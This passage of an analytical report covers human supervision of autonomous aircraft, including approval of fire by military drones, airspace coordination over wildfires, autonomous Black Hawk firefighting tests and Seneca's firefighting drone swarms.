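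The arguments against individual approval concern jamming and speed. If a CCA cannot fire without a working link, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. Attacks may also develop faster than people can respond. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told reporters that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but that phrase does not specify which decisions are critical.

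Speed is a much stronger argument for automation in some engagements than in others. Two jets flying towards each other, each at 300 metres per second, take 100 seconds to close a gap of 60 kilometres. That is usually enough time to approve a target if the pilot is free to look at it. A missile approaching at 1,000 metres per second from 10 kilometres away leaves only ten seconds. Automatic defence against missiles is easier to justify because there is so little time and because the target has no crew.

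Permission given in advance can solve part of the jamming problem. A pilot could approve an attack on one identified aircraft while the link still works, and the CCA could finish that attack after losing contact. Similarly, under the 2012 edition of the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft that lost communications was allowed to attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. With this limit, the CCA could not attack anything that appeared later, and its side might lose aircraft as a result. In a war against an opponent with far more aircraft, commanders would be under great pressure to widen the permission from one aircraft to a group, and then to everything in an area.

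At that point nobody is approving individual attacks, even though a human signed the order. For the CCAs now in production, the Air Force could test how much it loses by requiring a human to approve each attack. In an exercise like Emerald Flag, it could jam the links during half of the simulated attacks and count the chances to shoot that the CCAs missed while waiting for permission. It would also have to count the friendly and civilian tracks that they would have attacked if they hadn't needed permission.

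## Who controls the air over a wildfire

Firefighting aircraft fly low, close together and often in smoke, so collision is one of their main dangers. US fire services therefore control who may enter the air over a fire, when and at what height. An uncrewed aircraft has to fit into this system, and its supervisor has to do work that a pilot on board does now.

### The drone over the Palisades fire

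On 9 January 2025 a man launched a small drone from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage from the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of the drone. It hit a Canadair CL-415, a water-scooping aeroplane with a crew of two that the government of Quebec had supplied. These details come from his plea agreement, as summarised in *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, 2025).

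The crew landed safely. The drone had made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches (8 by 15 centimetres) in the left wing and bent part of the structure inside it, according to AVweb's *Little Drone, Big Damage*. The aeroplane returned to service on 14 January after being unavailable for three to five days, depending on the account. A spokesman for Cal Fire, the state firefighting agency, said that all aircraft fighting the fire stayed grounded for nearly half an hour while officials made sure the sky was clear (*Quebec plane fighting L.A. fires grounded after being struck by drone*).

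The drone's owner pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour. In September 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison followed by 30 days of home detention, and to 150 hours of community service, according to AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025). Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash into Palisades firefighting plane* (2025) reports a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution for the repairs and the rent Los Angeles County had paid for the grounded aeroplane. The judge said the drone could have brought the aeroplane down and that a prison sentence was necessary to deter others.

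The FBI took charge of the investigation. The NTSB did not determine a probable cause and does not plan to publish a report, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Canadair CL-415 C-GQBE, Thursday 9 January 2025* (2025). The court records describe what the drone's owner did, but not whether the crew could have seen the drone.

The collision shows how much damage a small drone can do, and that the fire's air supervisors cannot direct an aircraft they don't know about. It is not evidence that supervised autonomy failed, or that a fire service's own drones are unsafe, because this was a hobby drone that its owner was flying himself. The FAA had already banned drones from the area, but a ban works only when people know about it and obey it.

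### Rings and layers

That ban was a temporary flight restriction, a legal order from the FAA that limits air traffic in a particular area. Medical and police flights, among others, can still enter lawfully. Firefighting aircraft also follow their own procedure, called the Fire Traffic Area. Its structure resembles the airspace around a smaller airport with a control tower, according to the Arizona Pilots Association's *Wildfire Avoidance for Aviators* (2025). Every wildfire has a Fire Traffic Area, even before any aircraft arrives.

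The procedure uses two rings around the fire, 12 and 7 nautical miles (22 and 13 kilometres) from its centre. At or before the outer ring, an approaching pilot calls the air tactical group supervisor, who usually circles above the fire in an aeroplane. The pilot must not cross the inner ring without clearance. The supervisor replies with a height to fly at, the positions of other aircraft and hazards such as power lines. A pilot who cannot comply must stay outside the inner ring until the supervisor issues a different clearance.

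The reply also contains an altimeter setting. An altimeter calculates height from air pressure, which changes with the weather, so everyone over the fire has to use the same setting. An error of a tenth of an inch of mercury shifts the reading by about 100 feet, which matters when helicopters have only the lowest 500 feet to themselves or share that space with other aircraft.

The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) writes common standards for US fire agencies, which each agency can choose to adopt. In its standards for official drones, NWCG (2024) lists the typical heights of aircraft over a fire:

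| Aircraft | Typical height above the ground |
|---|---|
| Large surveillance drones | 3,500 feet and above |
| Air tactical supervisor in an aeroplane | 2,000 to 2,500 feet |
| Airtankers waiting to drop | 1,000 to 1,500 feet |
| Airtankers manoeuvring to drop, and lead planes | 150 to 1,000 feet |
| Helicopters | Up to 500 feet |
| Small drones | Up to 1,200 or 2,500 feet, depending on type |

The altitude layers keep the supervisor well above the working aircraft, but they do not separate all the aircraft from each other. A helicopter and an airtanker can both be at 300 feet, so the supervisor has to send them to different places or bring them in at different times. Small drones can be at the same altitude as almost any other aircraft except the large drones.

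### Two helicopters cleared to the same height

A collision between two crewed helicopters near Cabazon, California, on 6 August 2023 showed the limits of this procedure. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) reconstructs their flights to the same fire. One was a Bell 407 on a training flight for helicopter coordinators, who direct the helicopters at a fire from the air, and the other was a Skycrane, a large helicopter carrying a water tank.

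Mountains probably blocked the helicopters' first radio calls to the supervisor. The Bell's pilot turned a full circle outside the inner ring, got clearance to fly at or below 2,500 feet above sea level, and descended to that height. The Skycrane's crew did not wait outside the ring. When the supervisor cleared them, about a minute after they called, they were already about a nautical mile inside it at roughly 4,000 feet.

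The supervisor gave the Skycrane the same 2,500-foot limit. Its crew accepted it but climbed to about 4,300 feet, probably to clear a ridge, then descended at up to 3,000 feet per minute. They reached 2,500 feet three seconds before their right wheel struck the Bell, killing all three people in it. The NTSB blamed the Skycrane crew for entering far above their cleared height, which led to the steep descent, and for failing to see and avoid the Bell.

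Software could follow parts of this procedure more reliably than the crew did, by holding an aircraft outside the inner ring until someone entered a clearance and by rejecting a height that the terrain made impossible. But the supervisor had cleared both helicopters to fly to the same fire at 2,500 feet or below, and the rules relied on the pilots to see and avoid each other. A helicopter with nobody aboard needs another way to avoid other aircraft. Both helicopters appear in recorded ADS-B data, so a receiver with a traffic alert might have helped. Cal Fire planned new training and procedures after the NTSB's findings, according to Campa, in *NTSB*.

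### From a request to a water drop

The incident commander sets the objectives for the whole response, such as holding the fire on one side of a road. The air tactical supervisor turns these objectives into tasks for aircraft. In its standards for aerial supervision, NWCG (2024) describes this supervisor as an "airborne firefighter" who manages air traffic, assigns aircraft, judges the results and links aircraft with the people on the ground. When there are many helicopters, a helicopter coordinator can take over managing them. Before an airtanker drops, a lead plane may fly low along its path to look for hazards and show the tanker's crew where to go.

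Suppose flames start to cross a firebreak that a ground crew is digging below a burning slope. The crew's leader radios for water. The air tactical supervisor has other requests too, and may make this crew wait if the incident commander has given priority to a group of houses. If the crew has priority, the supervisor chooses a helicopter and clears it to fly a particular route from a lake to the slope. The pilot reports lifting off and must ask before leaving the assigned height.

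Near the slope, the pilot talks to the crew's leader, who describes the target by a landmark or a position on the firebreak. The leader warns everyone nearby, moves them out of the path and confirms that the area is clear. The CL-415's full load of 1,600 US gallons of water weighs about six tonnes, and a low drop of that size can knock people over or bring down branches.

The pilot looks for people below and releases the water only if the path still appears clear. If someone calls a stop or walks into the path, the pilot flies past and tries again. After the drop, the crew's leader and the air tactical supervisor can tell the pilot whether the water landed in the right place.

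Either the crew's leader or the pilot can prevent the release. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 90 metres in a minute, so the leader's confirmation can quickly go out of date. On a crewed helicopter, the pilot makes up for this by looking just before the drop. On an uncrewed one, designers would have to require a second confirmation from the leader at that point, or show the approach path to an operator who could still cancel the drop.

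### Rules for official drones

Fire agencies already use drones to map fires, watch their edges and start controlled burns. Most of the requirements below come from the April 2024 edition of NWCG's drone standards. NWCG (2025) announced an updated edition in April 2025, so some details may have changed.

A drone pilot needs an airspace authorisation, approval from the incident commander or a delegate, and clearance from the air tactical supervisor or another aerial supervisor. If no aerial supervisor is present, the pilot has to coordinate with any aircraft that are there. Drones often take off from inside both rings, so the pilot has to complete the entry procedure before takeoff.

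The drone pilot must listen to the fire's radio frequencies and should not fly without radio contact with the people in the air and on the ground. The drone must be able to fly at an assigned height using the common altimeter setting. Large drones on contract carry transponders, but the smaller ones have neither transponders nor ADS-B, so the supervisor has to rely on the drone pilot to report their position.

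Drones have to give way to all crewed aircraft, which is stricter than the right-of-way rule in the FAA's proposed Part 108. In one of NWCG's examples, a helicopter pilot calls from 12 nautical miles away while a drone is the only aircraft at the fire. The drone's pilot replies with the drone's height and location. The helicopter pilot plans to stay 1,000 feet above it, and the drone returns to land. At 120 knots, the helicopter would arrive in six minutes, so the drone's pilot would have little time to spare.

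If a drone loses its command link, it flies back to its launch site. On the way it may cross a helicopter's path, and its pilot can no longer steer it clear. The pilot can still warn everyone by radio, because the radio is on the ground, unlike the one the Caravans' remote pilots use.

If the pilot loses control of the drone, loses communication with it or can no longer see it, NWCG requires people to clear the affected airspace and suspend flights there. They then wait until the drone must have run out of battery or fuel. This might take 20 minutes for a small quadcopter, but some large fixed-wing drones can fly for 14 hours, which is too long to reasonably keep other aircraft away from part of a major fire. A transponder would help because it might let controllers see where the drone had gone.

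An uncrewed helicopter carrying hours of fuel would need a better plan for losing its link. The supervisor could assign it an exit route and height in its first clearance. If the link failed, the helicopter would follow that route out beyond the inner ring and land at an agreed place. Everyone would know where it was going, but the supervisor would have to update the route whenever another aircraft or the fire moved into it.

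### The firing boss and the drone pilot

In the drone standards, the closest equivalent to a tablet operator is the team that lights controlled burns by dropping small plastic spheres that catch fire from a drone. A firing boss, who supervises the lighting of the fire, stands beside the pilot and watches the drone's position on the control screen. The boss points to where the fire should start, and the pilot repeats the planned pattern back before flying it. They use the same sequence of commands as a helicopter crew, from "prepare to fire" to "stop firing".

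The firing boss knows where the burn should go, and the pilot flies the drone. NWCG requires a second remote pilot on these flights, who can be a trainee. It found that pilots with a strong wildfire background do the work better. A soldier who learned to use a tablet in under an hour, like the sergeant at Northern Strike, would lack both that background and a pilot's training.

People on the ground also found a small, quiet drone harder to keep track of than a helicopter, so the firing boss has to announce more often where it is and where it is dropping the spheres. An uncrewed helicopter would be loud enough to notice, but a crew could not tell from the noise whether it was about to drop water on them or fly past.

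### Sharing the picture of the sky

An air tactical supervisor who relies on voice radio has to remember where every small drone is. Each additional aircraft adds more calls, and teams of drones would make this worse unless one operator spoke for the whole team. NASA's ACERO project (Advanced Capabilities for Emergency Response Operations) is developing portable airspace tools for fire crews, which could relieve the supervisor of some of this work.

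A shared map could show the planned routes of all official drones and warn pilots if their routes crossed. It would have to work without mobile coverage, which is often poor in the mountains, and visibly mark any position that had stopped updating. Otherwise, a supervisor might clear a helicopter through a place that a drone had entered a minute earlier.

A reliable map of cooperating aircraft would still miss a drone like the one that intruded over the Palisades, unless the drone broadcast its position or other sensors detected it. The most informative field trial would put real air tactical supervisors in charge of mixed crewed and uncrewed traffic, with the map on some days and only radio on others. Researchers could count the conflicts nobody noticed and measure the time supervisors spent on the radio. They should also cut the map's connection without warning, because people who have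 come to depend on a map may be worse at managing without it.

### What a tablet operator could take over

A trained operator could do much of the pilot's routine work for an uncrewed helicopter. The operator could mark the lake and the drop point, enter the height and route the supervisor had cleared, and order the helicopter to wait or leave. Software could send the helicopter's position automatically. If the operator stood near the ground crew, they could agree on the target by looking at the same map, which should cause fewer misunderstandings than describing a burning tree over the radio.

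The air tactical supervisor, working to the incident commander's objectives, should decide which request the helicopter serves. The operator should not make this decision, because someone on one side of a hill cannot see the airtanker approaching from the other side and may not know that another crew is in greater danger. The incident commander should continue to decide whether uncrewed aircraft may fly at the fire. The crew's leader should still confirm that people are out of the way, because the leader is most likely to know where they all are.

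The hardest duty to transfer is looking for other aircraft. A tablet operator could not reliably do this from the ground, and the Caravan's traffic-avoidance system often failed to give suitable guidance at Hollister, even with ground radars. Wildfires have smoke and steep terrain, and usually no such radars. Flying the uncrewed helicopter beside a crewed command helicopter, as one team has done with a Black Hawk, lets a crew watch for other aircraft from the air but again puts people at risk.

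Alternatively, the supervisor could keep other aircraft out of the area whenever the uncrewed one drops water. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three crewed helicopters each drop water on one side of a fire every ten minutes, making 18 drops an hour. An uncrewed helicopter joins them and adds six drops an hour, but needs the area to itself for three minutes each time. If the others have to stop while it does this, they lose 30% of their time and about five drops an hour, so the extra helicopter adds almost nothing. A good supervisor could recover some of that loss by sending the others to refill while they waited. At night, when far fewer crewed aircraft fly, reserving the area would prevent far fewer drops.

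## An autonomous Black Hawk tested on live fires

Since 2023, Sikorsky and a Californian start-up called Rain have flown Sikorsky's optionally piloted Black Hawk against small test fires, with safety pilots on board. Rain's mission autonomy software finds a fire and plans the water drop, while Sikorsky's MATRIX system flies the helicopter. The results matter to several Californian fire services that already own the Firehawk, a Black Hawk with a 1,000-gallon (3,800-litre) water tank. The tests are good evidence that the two systems can together put out a small, prepared fire, but much weaker evidence that the helicopter could operate without a crew.

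### From propane rings to burning brush

According to Rain (2024), the helicopter's first flights covered a whole response, from a fire alert to a water drop and landing. The companies then hosted guests at Sikorsky's headquarters in Stratford, Connecticut, on 29 October 2024. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky And Rain Successfully Demonstrate Autonomous Flight With Wildfire Mission Autonomy* (2024) describes how the guests used a tablet to order the helicopter to take off, find a fire and drop water from a bucket hanging 60 feet (18 metres) below it. The target was a propane-fuelled ring 12 inches (30 centimetres) across, with flames no more than 6 inches tall. Three drops in a row each put out a ring in a crosswind of 8 to 10 knots.

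The tests in April 2025 near Hesperia, in Southern California, were harder. The helicopter flew a total of 24 hours over two weeks, at 3,300 feet and sometimes in gusts of up to 30 knots, according to Lockheed Martin's *Rain and Sikorsky Test Advanced Aerial Firefighting Technologies Using Autonomous Black Hawk®* (2025). It carried a 324-gallon (1,200-litre) bucket on a 40-foot line. San Bernardino County firefighters piled brush on three neighbouring hilltops and lit it. A large water tank stood less than a mile away. During one series of drops, a crewed command helicopter from the Orange County Fire Authority flew nearby and communicated with the Black Hawk.

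### One drop, step by step

In April a ground operator used a Rain tablet to assign each task. Lockheed Martin lists the tasks but does not always say which software did what, so the table is partly based on what each system is designed to do. The company reports only that the safety pilots kept their hands off the controls, so the last column lists what a pilot in that seat would have reason to watch.

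| Step | Rain's mission autonomy | MATRIX flight autonomy | Ground operator | Safety pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign the task | Turns the task into a plan | Takes off | Chooses the task | Engines and nearby aircraft |
| Reach the water | Guides the helicopter to the source | Flies the route | Sends the helicopter there | Wires and terrain |
| Fill the bucket | Manages the filling | Holds the hover | Orders the fill | Height, engine power and the line |
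| Find the fire | Searches with a thermal sensor and measures the fire | Flies the search | Orders the search and watches the video | Smoke and terrain |
| Compute the drop | Calculates path, speed, height and wind correction | Receives the path to fly | Sees the plan on the tablet | Whether the path looks safe |
| Release | Chooses the moment | Flies the run | Has ordered the drop | People below and the swing of the bucket |
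| Check and repeat | Keeps tracking the fire | Returns to the water | Can order another drop | Fuel |

Filling the bucket suits automation well. When the full bucket leaves the water, the helicopter takes on about 1.2 tonnes within seconds and has to add power without drifting sideways. The pilots also cannot easily see what they are lifting, as with a sling load.

Finding the fire was easier than it would be in a wildfire, because the target was a burning pile on a bare hilltop, a single hot object in a known area. A wildfire has a long, irregular edge, and the software also has to choose which part to attack.

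The drop calculation matters because water keeps moving forward after it leaves the bucket. Without air resistance, water released from 30 metres would take about 2.5 seconds to fall, and at 40 knots it would travel about 50 metres forward. A 10-knot crosswind could carry it as much as 13 metres sideways, and a 30-knot crosswind nearly 40. The software therefore has to release the water early and keep the aircraft upwind of the target, and it cannot correct for a gust that arrives after the release.

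Rain's software determined "the precise moment to release water", but Lockheed Martin does not say whether the operator had to approve each drop. If one order covered the search, the approach and the release, the operator was only on the loop for the drop and had a few seconds to cancel it. That was reasonable at a prepared site where firefighters could keep people clear. At a wildfire, the leader of the ground crew would need a way to stop a drop.

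It is also unclear who decided that a fire was out. The operator had live video and the fire's position on the tablet, but a pile that looks extinguished from the air can still smoulder underneath. The head of a company that supplies wildfire crews told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) that declaring a fire out will remain a job for ground crews "for the foreseeable future".

### How accurate and how independent

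Three hits out of three are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that hit only half the time would do as well in one set of three drops in eight. The drops also need not have been precise. Water from a bucket spreads over an area far wider than the 12-inch ring, so it could put out the ring even if the centre of the drop landed some distance away. For the April tests, the companies have published neither the number of drops nor how far they landed from the target.

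The companies have not published a count of interventions either. Crews took over at least once, to demonstrate the change from autonomous to piloted flight. FlightGlobal describes the April flights as "without pilot input", but Ryan, in *Firehawk Autonomy Development Moves Ahead*, writes of "limited pilot input", which is the safer description. A useful count would separate takeovers made for the demonstration from all others.

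The nearby water made the helicopter look more productive than it would be at many fires. If filling and dropping take three minutes in total and the helicopter averages 90 knots, it could deliver about 4,800 gallons an hour with a 324-gallon bucket when water is 1.5 kilometres away, but only about 1,400 when water is 15 kilometres away. A 1,000-gallon tank would raise the second figure to about 4,300, so when water is far away, the size of the load matters at least as much as the software.

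Rain had not yet flown its system with such a tank. In April 2025 it told a committee of the California State Assembly that a larger tank was still in simulation, according to the bill analyses in CalMatters' *AB 270* (2025). After the tests that month, Rain claimed its system was ready for deployment, Warwick reports in *Autonomy ‘Ready To Take On Wildfire Suppression Mission’*. That may be true for a helicopter with a small bucket and a crew on board, but a Firehawk releases more than three times as much water from its belly. The change in weight is therefore larger, the water falls from a different height and the software needs a new drop calculation.

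The fire agencies said little publicly about performance. Dan Munsey, San Bernardino County's fire chief, praised the technology in Lockheed Martin's announcement, mainly because attacking a fire early keeps it small. His department's own account, *County Fire Explores Autonomous Air Attack on Wildfires*, contains no measurements. Officials from NASA, the federal emergency agency and two Californian fire departments gave the companies feedback in Connecticut, but the companies did not publish it. PG&E (2025), a power company that part-funded the April tests, hopes to fit the system to its own Sikorsky helicopters, so it is not an independent evaluator.

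### The winds that ground helicopters

One reason to want an autonomous helicopter is to fight fires in winds that keep crews on the ground. In January 2025, Assemblymember Cottie Petrie-Norris proposed a three-year, $15 million trial in California in the hope of doing this, according to Politico's *Eat Dust, Drones* (2025). High winds had just grounded aircraft early in the Palisades and Eaton fires.

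The April tests are weak evidence for this use. ASCE reports that the helicopter picked up water in winds above 30 knots (about 35 mph) but dropped it in winds described only as "exceeding 20 knots". During the Los Angeles fires, gusts reached 72 mph near the Palisades fire and 79 mph near the Eaton fire, according to a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 270* (2025). Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so a 72 mph gust pushes about four times as hard as a 35 mph one.

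Software may react to a gust faster than a pilot, but it cannot give the helicopter more engine power or stop the wind from scattering the water. At a hearing, a lawmaker asked Fire Chief Fennessy whether autonomous helicopters would help significantly in high winds. He expected them to make some difference, but said it was "still to be determined" whether they would outperform ordinary Black Hawks and Firehawks.

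The bill, AB 270, would have required CAL FIRE to run the trial. After Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, complained that the plan had no clear measures of success, the committee added some, including performance in different winds, detection of people and equipment in the drop zone, coordination with crewed aircraft, and time spent in autonomous and manual flight. The operator would also have had to give the legislature its accident reports.

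These measures would have filled several gaps in the companies' results, although the list was optional and omitted drop accuracy. The committee also questioned whether the state needed to pay for a trial when demonstrations had already begun. But companies choose the conditions of a demonstration and what to publish, and the bill would have given the state more control over both. The Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025, and it died in January 2026.

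### What CAL FIRE agreed to

CAL FIRE announced a five-year collaboration with Sikorsky in September 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky And CAL FIRE Join Forces To Enhance Autonomous Aerial Firefighting Technologies* (2025) states that autonomy would reduce pilots' workload, improve their awareness of the situation and let them fly in "dangerous and deteriorating conditions, day or night". The partners could also "explore the development" of an autonomous Firehawk, which falls far short of an order.

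CAL FIRE's own statement was more cautious. Steve Robinson, an aviation official there, said the agency wanted to "determine how their advanced technologies could benefit" its helicopters and drones. He did not promise to fly a Firehawk without pilots, and reducing a pilot's workload implies keeping a pilot. FlightGlobal reports these aims accurately, but its phrase "without pilot input" could easily lead readers to conclude that CAL FIRE is about to fly its helicopters without pilots.

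There has been little sign of progress since the announcement. Pilots from CAL FIRE and the Los Angeles County and Orange County fire departments had already tried the optionally piloted Black Hawk in Connecticut before then, and CAL FIRE and Sikorsky do not appear to have published results from any joint test. Meanwhile, San Bernardino County, whose firefighters had lit the brush piles, has ordered five autonomous drones and plans to deploy them from 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones*).

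### Keeping the crew and automating the work

The simplest way to staff such a helicopter is to keep its pilots and let software do part of their job. The software could hold the hover over a lake, calculate the drop and keep the helicopter on its cleared route while the crew talked on the radio and looked for people and other aircraft. This fits CAL FIRE's stated aims and existing procedures at a fire. Agencies could also introduce one function at a time and turn off any that worked badly.

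A crew can also refuse a bad plan. If the software planned a run through smoke towards a power line missing from its map, the pilots might see the line and turn away. They would have to be paying attention, though, and the experiments on monitoring suggest that this will become harder after many good drops. Letting pilots fly some runs by hand would keep up their skills, but a few drops would be less accurate.

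CAL FIRE's two aims could also work against each other. If software reduces the pilots' workload in ordinary conditions, they have more capacity left when something goes wrong. If the agency then sends them into thicker smoke or stronger wind because the software can handle it, they lose that spare capacity. If the software failed, the crew would have to fly by hand in conditions the agency would not have sent them into without it. CAL FIRE could avoid this by keeping its present weather limits for crewed flights until it knows how often the software fails. Its crews would be safer, but they would not fly in worse weather than they do now.

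### A ground operator and an empty cockpit

If helicopters flew without a crew, a crash would kill no pilots, and a fire service could keep helicopters ready in remote places without housing pilots there. Maxwell Brodie, Rain's chief executive, told ASCE that he wants aircraft to reach a fire within ten minutes, and very often within five or six. According to the bill analyses, CAL FIRE's aircraft can reach the most remote areas it protects in about 20 minutes. Arriving earlier matters because a fire that one bucket can stop may soon need dozens of aircraft.

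Large helicopters are an expensive way to achieve this. At its top speed of 155 knots, a Firehawk covers about 24 kilometres in five minutes, so one base could protect a circle of roughly 1,800 square kilometres. Los Angeles County approved the purchase of a new Firehawk for $43.1 million, according to FireRescue1's *L.A. County approves $43.1M Firehawk helicopter purchase with 15% tariff* (2026). Ten at that price, each at its own base, would cost $431 million and protect less than a twentieth of California, even with no overlap. Converted Army helicopters would presumably be cheaper. Near Earth Autonomy's uncrewed Black Hawk, for example, began as a surplus aircraft, according to FlightGlobal.

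A quick arrival also complicates supervision, because a helicopter that gets there in six minutes may arrive before any fire crew. There would then be no ground operator, and no crew leader to confirm that people are out of the way, so someone in a distant centre would have to do both jobs through the cameras.

People may well be near the fire when the helicopter drops its water. Domenico Iannidinardo, whose company supplies fire crews in western Canada, told ASCE that many fires caused by people start in the evening or early night, when campers return with hot vehicles and light campfires. The people who started a fire may so still be beside it, perhaps trying to put it out, and 1.2 tonnes of water could injure them. The heat source might also be a harmless campfire. The remote operator should therefore check live pictures before approving each release, and the helicopter should keep its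 water if the link fails.

That protects people on the ground, but a helicopter with an empty cockpit still needs its own way to avoid traffic, and the operator may miss a fault that a pilot would feel. In April, firefighters controlled the site and safety pilots could watch for traffic, so the tests did not show that the system could protect people on the ground or avoid traffic on its own.

### Pilots by day, software by night

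A fire service could also share one helicopter between a crew and a ground operator. The pilots would fly it during the day and land at dusk, and the operator would send it back to the fire while the pilots slept. Otherwise, an aircraft as expensive as a Firehawk would stand idle overnight unless another crew was available. The helicopter would also have fewer crewed aircraft to avoid at night.

The day crew could make the night flights safer. After ten drops, they would know which lake was deep enough, where the wires were and how the wind came over the ridge. They could save a route they had flown and mark places to avoid, and the operator could restrict the helicopter to that route. The handover would have to include anything that had changed since, such as a ground crew that had moved down the slope.

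The Firehawk already has night-vision equipment, so crews can fly it in the dark. Night work is riskier, though, and ASCE notes that the pilots need special training. A service with enough trained and rested night crews would gain less from uncrewed aircraft than one that has to stop flying at sunset.

Smoke is more difficult because it can arrive mid-flight, when the pilots cannot get out. They could let MATRIX fly, but if it failed they would have to take over without seeing the ground. A sensible rule would be to hand the helicopter over to MATRIX only after landing. If smoke closed in during a crewed flight, the pilots would leave the area while they could still fly out by hand, even if the software could continue.

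The companies would also have to show that their sensors work in those conditions. Smoke scatters the light from a laser scanner and can hide a wire from an ordinary camera. A thermal camera can see through much of the smoke, but may not pick out a wire that is as warm as its background. Neither company has reported a test drop at night or in thick smoke. In November 2024 Brodie said he looked forward to demonstrating both.

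Flying day and night also leaves less time for repairs. If the helicopter flew eight hours with its crew and another eight without, inspections scheduled by flight hours would come due in half as many days. Mechanics would need a night shift, and after an uncrewed flight they would have to look for small faults without a pilot's report of how the helicopter had felt.

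## Firefighting drones supervised by fire crews

Most fire departments cannot afford a Firehawk. Seneca, a Californian start-up, offers them a set of five much smaller drones for attacking fires in their first minutes, and one person is supposed to supervise all five. San Bernardino County ordered one set in October 2026. Ryan reports that it should arrive in the first half of 2027 and that the county wants to start flying before that year's peak fire season. Aspen, a Colorado ski town among dense forests, signed up earlier. In February 2026 it planned to begin that summer, according to Denver7's *Aspen to become first city in the country to use wildland firefighting*, but it now expects to use the drones on real fires in 2027 at the earliest.

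### From the alarm to the refill

HeliOps, relying largely on the company's own information, describes a sequence that begins when a camera or a 911 caller reports smoke. A dispatcher turns the report into a GPS waypoint and uploads it to the drones, which stand on a trailer or outside a fire station. The dispatcher or another operator then launches them from an app. DroneXL (2026) instead describes drones that launch themselves when the call comes through local dispatch, while a remote operator supervises. The operator would then be on the loop for the launch rather than in it, so a buyer should ask which launch method the system uses.

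Operators can draw no-fly zones in advance, for example around schools or power lines, and the software keeps the drones out of them. The drones fly to the waypoint at about 35 miles an hour and search for heat. Once they find it, they descend to a height between 15 and 25 feet, which the software chooses based on the wind. The first drone sprays its whole load, then the second takes its place, and so on until all five are empty.

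The operator can abort the mission or change its settings at any time. But in this account nobody has to approve the spraying, so the software decides when to spray and what to aim at.

At the trailer, one person refills each drone's tank and changes its battery. When firefighters reach the scene, they decide whether the drones should make another run, according to TechSpot. By then, the software may have finished the first attack before anyone has seen the fire except through a camera.

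### Sixty gallons of water

Seneca claims that a set of five drones can deliver more than 500 gallons of foam. Each drone carries about 100 pounds of liquid, or roughly 12 gallons (45 litres), so the set carries about 60 gallons, and the rest of the foam's volume is air. Stuart Landesberg, Seneca's chief executive, told HeliOps that the liquid expands at least fivefold but less than fifteenfold, so five drones could produce between 300 and 900 gallons of foam. The company's figure is therefore possible, but the 1,000 gallons given in some press reports is too high for this load.

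When Cal Fire tested Seneca's aircraft on 15 July 2026, a local television station reported that each weighed about 400 pounds and carried about 20 gallons. DroneXL noted that this did not match earlier descriptions of a drone people could lift by hand. Cal Fire most likely tested the Argo-3, a heavier version of the original Argo-1.

Foam clings to leaves and bark where plain water would run off. But the air in it absorbs almost no heat, so a comparison with a helicopter should count only the water. A Firehawk's 1,000-gallon tank holds nearly 17 times as much water as five Argo-1s. Landesberg told Denver7 that a set has "about as much suppression as a full wildland engine". His comparison is between the drones' foam and the engine's water, although an engine's crew can make foam too.

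Seneca's claim about speed is more plausible. The company promises to reach a fire within five to ten minutes of detection. A drone averaging 30 miles an hour flies five miles (8 kilometres) in ten minutes, so Seneca could keep its promise for fires within that distance if the drones leave at once. If the dispatcher takes two minutes to launch them, they can reach only four miles in time, and the area they can protect shrinks by more than a third.

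Five miles is also about as far as a loaded drone can go and still return. The round trip takes 20 minutes at that speed, and HeliOps gives the endurance as up to about 20 minutes. A drone would therefore have little or no time to search for a fire at the edge of its range, though it would need less power to fly home after dropping its load.

After the first attack, the time one person needs to service the drones at the trailer may limit the system more than the drones do. Seneca says that one person can service a drone in less than five minutes and is aiming for two. At five minutes each, that person can send out 12 flights an hour, carrying 144 gallons of water in total. At two minutes each, five drones attacking a fire two miles away and spraying for a minute per flight could deliver about 330 gallons an hour, slightly more than the bucket on Sikorsky's test Black Hawk holds in one load.

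Landesberg calls the drones "the next best thing at two orders of magnitude less cost", which would be a hundredth of the price of a helicopter. Aspen expects to pay about $2.5 million over five years, all from private donors, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Aspen Fire to launch state-of-the-art fire drones as early as next year* (2026). Los Angeles County's $43.1 million Firehawk costs about 17 times as much. The two cost almost the same per gallon of water carried, around $42,000 for the drones and $43,000 for the helicopter. The Firehawk also needs pilots, fuel and mechanics, but it should last far longer than five years. The drones' main advantage is that a small department can raise the $500,000 a year they cost.

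### Prescribed burns, but no wildfires

By November 2026 the drones had fought only prescribed burns, which land managers light on purpose. The burns were in California, with support from Seneca's staff, according to KJZZ's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones*. At a prescribed burn, the crew knows where the fire is and has chosen a day with suitable weather. Such flights can show that a drone hits what it aims at, but they show much less about how often it would find and stop an unexpected fire.

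Joe Stutler, who has no connection with Aspen Fire or Seneca, has been a firefighter for nearly 60 years and spent decades as an incident commander on wildfires. He likes the idea of fighting fires at night, when crewed aircraft are often grounded, and would try the drones if he could get them. But he told KJZZ, "I haven't seen any results." He said he would still have to send in ground crews, because he has very seldom seen even a 3,000-gallon water drop put out a fire.

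Charles Werner, a former fire chief, founded DRONERESPONDERS, a group for emergency services that use drones. He is very optimistic about the idea but doubts that these drones are big enough, and regards them as a first step towards something larger.

Landesberg replies that the drones will not replace airtankers on big fires and that no technology solves every problem. Andy Fisher, Aspen's deputy fire chief, wants to send them to remote lightning fires while they are still smouldering. Fisher's chief, Jake Andersen, said crews could take an hour or two to reach a fire on a mountaintop, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Drones impulsados por IA están llegando para ayudar a combatir incendios forestales* (2026). He hopes the drones can take turns, each arriving as another leaves to refill.

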